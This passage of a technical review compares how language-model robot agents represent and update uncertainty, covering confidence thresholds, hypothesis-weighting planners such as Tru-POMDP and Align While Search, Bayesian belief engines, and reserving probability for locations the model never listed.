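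A threshold on the model's confidence can be applied from outside the model, without a probe. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, applied one to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model then answered 63.7% of the questions and got 9.4% of those wrong, compared with 23.6% when it answered all of them. Over 1,000 questions, the threshold would prevent about 176 wrong answers and withhold about 187 right ones. But Ortiz also cut the videos from 18 frames to 6, and concludes that this control "is not epistemic". A threshold that works on ordinary videos does not necessarily detect missing evidence.

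In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) showed that slightly altering an image on purpose could make a model more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, without changing the wording of either. Probes on the model's activations were also vulnerable. Such tampering is a concern mainly for robots with adversaries, but it means that a confidence threshold must be tested separately from the answers.

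Another option is to ask the model to justify its confidence. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues that a statement such as "I'm 95% sure" is testimony rather than a measurement, and should be judged by the reasons behind it. This approach is vulnerable to invented observations like those in TRAPSBench, because a model that makes up a bouncing ball can cite the bounce as its reason. The surrounding software would have to check each cited observation against a log of where the camera pointed.

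If the signal is absent, the robot needs better evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash additional input for 209 misleading views. A depth map raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 33%, but it also raised the share that followed appearances from 57% to 65%. A second picture from a better position raised correct answers to 51%.

The robot can use a record kept outside the language model to decide when to gather that evidence. An occupancy grid, for example, marks the space behind a sofa as unknown regardless of what the model's activations contain. The grid would not flag the two objects in the misleading view, because the robot has observed both. For those, the software could apply a geometric rule, such as requiring a second view whenever one object is much closer to the camera than the other.

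## Household agents given an explicit record of what may be true

An occupancy grid can mark the inside of a cupboard as unknown, but it can't represent that a mug is more likely to be there than in the oven. Some household agents therefore keep an explicit record of such possibilities, separate from the growing text log of past actions and observations. The language model usually proposes the possibilities. Other software may then weigh them, update them or use them to choose the next action. The weakness is that an agent can't become more confident in a possibility missing from the record.

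### Searching by habit

Without an explicit record of what may be true, an agent may search where it learned to search, regardless of what it finds. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Align While Search* with a language model fine-tuned on expert searches through simulated homes. They gave it new rooms that resembled the training rooms but had objects in different places. The agent repeated a route from training in 84.5% of searches.

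The test for a repeat was loose. A search counted as a repeat if it covered at least a third of the route from the most similar training room, and the comparison treated cabinet 2 and cabinet 5 as the same place. An agent that sensibly looks for cups in cabinets in every kitchen would often meet this test. More than half of the failures came from searches that repeated a route, but most searches overall also repeated one, so this does not establish that repetition caused the failures.

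GPT-4o-mini, without the extra training, also often repeated action sequences. Only 21% of its sequences were distinct, even though every run had a different room layout and target, compared with 50% for Bae and colleagues' method.

### Tru-POMDP: weighing possible kitchens

Tang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Tru-POMDP*, built a planner for requests that leave out both what the person wants and where it is. It asks a language model for hypotheses in three stages:

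1. The model proposes up to three sets of objects that might satisfy the request, each with a confidence score.
2. It chooses a destination for each object.
3. For each object out of sight, it proposes up to three closed places where the object might be, again with confidence scores.

A hypothesis combines one answer from each stage, so it describes both a possible goal and a possible arrangement of the kitchen. Its weight is the product of its confidence scores, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. If each of three object sets contains two hidden objects, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses.

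In one of the paper's tasks, someone preparing for a housewarming party asked the robot to make sure the snacks were clearly visible. The robot identified chips, a croissant, an apple and iced tea within 4 steps, and placed them all on surfaces within 8.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the record changes. The robot can see a croissant and an apple but no chips. The model assigns a 0.7 probability to the person wanting the chips and the croissant, and 0.3 to the chips and the apple. For the chips' location, it assigns 0.6 to the snack cabinet, 0.3 to a drawer and 0.1 to the drinks cabinet. The robot then opens the snack cabinet and finds no chips.

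| Wanted | Chips are in | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, croissant | Snack cabinet | 0.42 | 0 |
| Chips, croissant | Drawer | 0.21 | 0.525 |
| Chips, croissant | Drinks cabinet | 0.07 | 0.175 |
| Chips, apple | Snack cabinet | 0.18 | 0 |
| Chips, apple | Drawer | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| Chips, apple | Drinks cabinet | 0.03 | 0.075 |

The software deletes the two hypotheses that the observation contradicts. The remaining hypotheses had a total weight of 0.40, above the paper's threshold of 0.3, so the software only rescales them. If the model had given the snack cabinet a 0.75 chance, the remaining weight would have been 0.25. The software would have prompted the model for new hypotheses that fit everything observed so far, and given them the other 0.75.

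A separate planner chooses the next action by simulating sequences of up to 20 actions and observations. In the tests, the agent earned 1,000 points for completing a task and lost 5 for each manipulation and up to 27 for moving. The planner gives no bonus for gathering information and values looking only by its effect on the whole plan's score. Beyond the simulated actions, it uses a short program that OpenAI's o1 model wrote once for all tasks.

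### What Tru-POMDP's parts contribute

Tang and colleagues ran 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens, each with up to 29 closed places, and used GPT-4.1 throughout. ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, succeeded in less than 20% of tasks with three or more unseen target objects. A more detailed prompt raised this to around 40%. An earlier planner that called the language model repeatedly during its simulations exceeded the ten-minute planning limit in every task. Tru-POMDP succeeded more often than all of them.

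They also removed or replaced one part at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Keep only the most likely hypothesis | Much worse, because the planner could not recover when the hypothesis was wrong |
| Write a new list at every step | Worse on hard tasks, with planning up to three times as long |
| Ask for complete hypotheses in a single query | Worse than keeping only one hypothesis |
| Replace the o1-written program with random actions | Much worse |
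| Let the language model choose actions from the list | The lowest success rate of all the versions |

A longer list of poor hypotheses therefore does not help. Even a good list was not enough when the language model had to choose the actions.

The tests probably made the model's guesses look better than they would be in real homes. GPT-4o chose where to put the objects and GPT-4.1 guessed where they were, and two models from the same company are likely to share assumptions about where things go in a kitchen. The robot's observations also contained no errors, and its prompt listed arrangements that had already failed to satisfy the request, which a household robot would need to learn from its owner.

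### Align While Search: choosing the most informative place

Tru-POMDP estimates the location of each hidden object separately, so finding plates in a cabinet doesn't raise the weight of hypotheses that put the bowls there too. Align While Search does use clues of this kind. Its language model starts by writing three guesses about the household, such as "cabinets contain cups", and the software turns them into scores for types of place. Before each move, the agent picks three promising types it has not explored and has the model predict what it would see at each. The agent then uses the scores to calculate the expected information gain and goes where it is largest.

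In one version, the model updates the scores by naming places to boost or suppress. The software adds 1 to a boosted score, halves a suppressed one and rescales them all. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in the cabinet, the drawer or the sink. If the agent finds the sink empty, and the model boosts the cabinet and suppresses the sink, the scores become 73% for the cabinet, 18% for the drawer and 9% for the sink. Bayes' rule would give the cabinet and drawer 50% each and the sink 0. A further step lowers the score of the place just checked, but a fixed rule still determines how much the cabinet's score increases.

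The scores are useful for ranking places but too high to be read as probabilities. The 117 checks that found the object had an average score of 0.45, and the 555 that did not averaged 0.31. Across all checks, the average score was about 0.34, but the agent found the object only 17% of the time. This may be partly because a score covers all the cabinets in a room while the agent checks one. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that they use information gain mainly for ranking.

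It is less clear how much the information gain adds. If the probabilities are exact and looking never misses the object, the most informative place to look is always the most likely one. A yes-or-no result is most informative when its probability is closest to 50%, and no other place can be closer to 50% than the most likely one. The two rules can differ only if a look also reveals something about other places, as a cabinet full of plates might. These are the results in ALFWorld:

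| How the agent chose the next place | Success | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.6% | 19.8 |
| Highest score, never updated | 82.8% | 14.5 |
| Highest score, updated | 82.4% | 11.7 |
| Largest predicted information gain | 87.4% | 13.8 |

Starting with a sensible guess accounts for most of the improvement over random search. Choosing by information gain added 5 percentage points, or about seven tasks in this test set, and took two more steps than choosing the highest updated score. In a separate test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the agent did slightly better with no weight on information gain (84.3%) than with the default weight (81.3%).

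Information gain also ignores the penalty for reaching and opening each place. Suppose the snack cabinet has a 60% chance of holding the chips and a penalty of 30 points, while the drawer has a 30% chance and a penalty of 10. The expected penalty for searching these two places is 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 if the agent tries the cabinet first, and 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 31 if it tries the drawer first. A planner like Tru-POMDP's can choose the drawer, but one that maximises information gain goes to the cabinet.

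On ALFWorld tasks in homes the agents had not trained on, Align While Search succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary fine-tuned agent. Without extra training, it succeeded 76.0% of the time with Llama 70B, compared with 60.5% for ReflAct, which has the model write down its current situation before acting. With GPT-4, ReflAct did better, with 93.3% to 90.0%. A separate record may help weaker models more, but none of these tests used a 2026 model.

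### Belief-State Engine: probabilities the language model cannot change

The language model contributes to almost every number in *Align While Search* but to none in *Belief-State Engine*, where a designer lists the possible states and supplies the starting probabilities, the effects of actions and the reliability of observations. A small program applies Bayes' rule after each observation, and the language model chooses an action from the resulting probabilities alone.

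The paper tested this in September 2026 on the puzzle in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. It used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and ran each method 40 times. When GPT-4o saw only the latest sound, it opened a door immediately and was right 32 times, or 80%. Having it describe its own belief in words produced the same result. With the probabilities from the separate program, it listened another 1.45 times on average and was right 38 times, or 95%. The best plan, which is to listen until one side leads by two sounds, would be right about 97% of the time.

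That advantage may be smaller than it looks. Another 25 runs with the same settings were right only 84% of the time, close to the other methods' 80%. In a second test domain, the methods' returns did not clearly differ.

A correct belief also does not ensure that the agent looks often enough. The paper's sample instruction is to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. This works in the original puzzle, where the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100. If the penalty were 10, opening after one sound would have an expected value of 7, and an agent following the instruction would open. But listening until one side leads by two sounds would be worth about 7.7, even after subtracting 1 for each further sound.

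The paper proves that an agent of this kind acts only on its belief, but it doesn't prove that the agent chooses the best action. In Tru-POMDP's tests, the version that gave the language model a list of weighted hypotheses and let it choose performed worst. A kitchen has far more possible states and plans than a puzzle with two doors and three actions.

### CLUE: hypotheses tied to places on a map

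A robot in an unfamiliar building may not start with a list of cabinets and drawers. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes CLUE, a system that builds a map as the robot moves and uses it to find places that match the language model's hypotheses.

In one task, a Spot robot had to find the barrel with hazardous contents. CLUE found three possible barrels in its map. On inspection, one was not a barrel and the other two had tarps over them. The robot removed the tarps and read the signs underneath, one of which identified dangerous chemicals.

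The map stores a numerical description of how each small volume of space looks. CLUE compares these descriptions with a phrase such as "barrel" and with background words such as "wall" and "ground". It groups the volumes that match the phrase well enough and calculates where the robot should stand to inspect each group. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, the model can try "backpack" and then "bag".

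CLUE keeps its record in words instead of probabilities. After each observation, the language model lists what is confirmed, suspected, ruled out and still to be found out. It then chooses whether to search the map, inspect something, move an object or answer.

The formal goal gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for running out of actions. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than running out of actions only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. But CLUE doesn't calculate that probability, so the language model has to judge when it has enough evidence.

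On 15 tasks in three real environments, CLUE's success rate was within 7 percentage points of an oracle's and more than four times that of a language-model planner without feedback. One task in 15 is 6.7 points, so the gap from the oracle could be a single task. In supporting experiments, systems that built a detailed map and then searched it succeeded about a third as often as CLUE. Searching the map could find a barrel under a tarp, but the robot had to move the tarp to read the sign.

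### InfoSeeker: when actions do not work as expected

These methods all assume something about what actions do, and that assumption may be wrong too. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that always moves one unit too far to the right. If the planner sends it to (3, 2), it arrives at (4, 2), and retrying the same command will never correct the error.

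Their method, InfoSeeker, has the language model carry out tests before it makes or revises a plan. It might send the arm to two more positions and find the same error each time. It writes this down, and to reach (7, 4) it sends the arm to (6, 4). Fang and Ke compared it with four versions of earlier planners. These are some of the success rates when actions or starting conditions differed from what the model would expect:

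| Task | Gemini Flash 2.0: InfoSeeker | Best alternative | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that misses by a fixed amount | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Robot with reversed controls | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| Paint tubes with wrong labels | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| Several stacks of blocks, unknown inventory | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points is the difference in the first row for Gemini. The benefit was much smaller with GPT-4o, and in the last row InfoSeeker did worse than the best alternative with both models. Both models are old, so the size of the gain may be different with current ones.

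InfoSeeker gathers information before each plan without calculating whether the information is worth the extra actions. This helps if the robot's arm is faulty, but a robot with a working arm would use those actions to confirm what it already assumed.

### Who supplies the belief and who decides to look

The systems divide the work differently:

| System | Who supplies the starting belief | Who updates it | Who decides to look |
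|---|---|---|---|
| Tru-POMDP | Language model | Software deletes contradicted hypotheses, and the model adds new ones when few remain | Planner, by expected result |
| Align While Search | Language model | Language model and fixed scoring rules | Software, by information gain that the model predicts |
| Belief-State Engine | Designer | Separate program, by Bayes' rule | Language model |
| CLUE | Language model, in words | Language model, after map searches and inspections | Language model |
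| InfoSeeker | Language model, in words | Language model, after tests | A fixed cycle, with tests that the model chooses |

Only Tru-POMDP compares the penalty for looking with the effect of looking on the rest of the plan. This comparison depends on the language model's confidence scores, which Tang and colleagues do not calibrate.

### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose a mug is on a shelf in the garage, but the language model lists only a cabinet, a drawer and a dishwasher as possible locations. One agent divides all the probability among those three, while another reserves 10% for "somewhere else". Both check the cabinet and then the drawer, and we assume they always see the mug if it is where they look.

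| | Cabinet | Drawer | Dishwasher | Somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three places only** | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Cabinet empty | 0 | 75% | 25% | – |
| Drawer empty | 0 | 0 | 100% | – |
| **With 10% reserved** | 54% | 27% | 9% | 10% |
| Cabinet empty | 0 | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Drawer empty | 0 | 0 | 47% | 53% |

If the owner now asks where the mug is, the agent without a reserve is certain that the mug is in the dishwasher. It calculates that opening the dishwasher would tell it nothing new, so it answers without looking and is wrong. The other agent gives the dishwasher about even odds, so it has a reason to check. Both agents applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the first started with a probability of zero for the garage, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

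If the first agent opens the dishwasher, every hypothesis has a probability of zero, so the update formula divides by zero. The Belief-State Engine then flags the observation for a person to review and continues from a fixed fallback belief. Its guarantees don't hold if the designer's model is wrong.

The warning may never come if looking is unreliable. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of missing the mug when it looks in the right place. An empty result then divides a place's weight by ten instead of removing it. After the agent has checked all three places once without finding the mug, all three weights have fallen by the same factor, so the probabilities are back at 60%, 30% and 10%. The agent would search the same places again in the same order. If it had reserved 10% for "somewhere else" at the start, that probability would reach 53% after the first round and 92% after the second.

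Tru-POMDP has no reserve, but its threshold serves a similar purpose. In this example, the surviving weight is 0.4 after the first look, so it continues with the old list. After the second look, the weight falls below 0.3, and it prompts the model for more hypotheses before opening the dishwasher. This works only if the model proposes the right place. It also comes too late for an agent that has to answer after the first look, when the old list still seems adequate.

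The prompt also gives the robot no way to represent that the household has run out of chips, because it allows only closed places in the kitchen as hiding places and requires their probabilities to add up to 1. Every test task had a solution, so the tests did not show what the robot would do in that case.

Align While Search can finish with "not found" when it runs out of steps, although its scores never include the possibility that the object is absent. CLUE's wider searches help when the map labels a backpack only as a bag, provided the model includes bags in the search, but they don't help if the important clue is something else. InfoSeeker's tests can reveal a possibility missing from the model's original assumptions, such as the faulty arm, but the model has to propose a test that would expose it.

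A designer could set the reserve from past searches. If the model's three suggestions left out the right place in 10% of them, 10% would be a reasonable starting value. The reserve does not tell the robot where to look, but once it becomes large, the robot can ask the model for more places, ask the owner, search the rest of the home in order, or report that it has not found the mug.

### Computing costs

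Keeping a record can save computation if the software reuses it. Tru-POMDP used fewer tokens than every method it was compared with, because it called the language model again only when few hypotheses remained.

Align While Search makes at least three extra model calls before each move to imagine what it would see. On ten sample tasks, one version used about 57,000 tokens and 134 seconds per task, and another, in which the model chose what to boost, used about 99,000 tokens. Both succeeded in nine of the ten. In the tiger puzzle, the agent with the Belief-State Engine used about 1,270 tokens per run, compared with 459 for the agent that saw only the latest sound, mainly because it listened more before opening a door. CLUE inspected only what seemed relevant, and the systems that described everything in advance used more than ten times as many vision-model tokens.

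A household robot should count this computing time when it decides whether to look. If predicting the contents of three cupboards takes 10 seconds and opening the nearest one takes 5, the robot may do better to open it.
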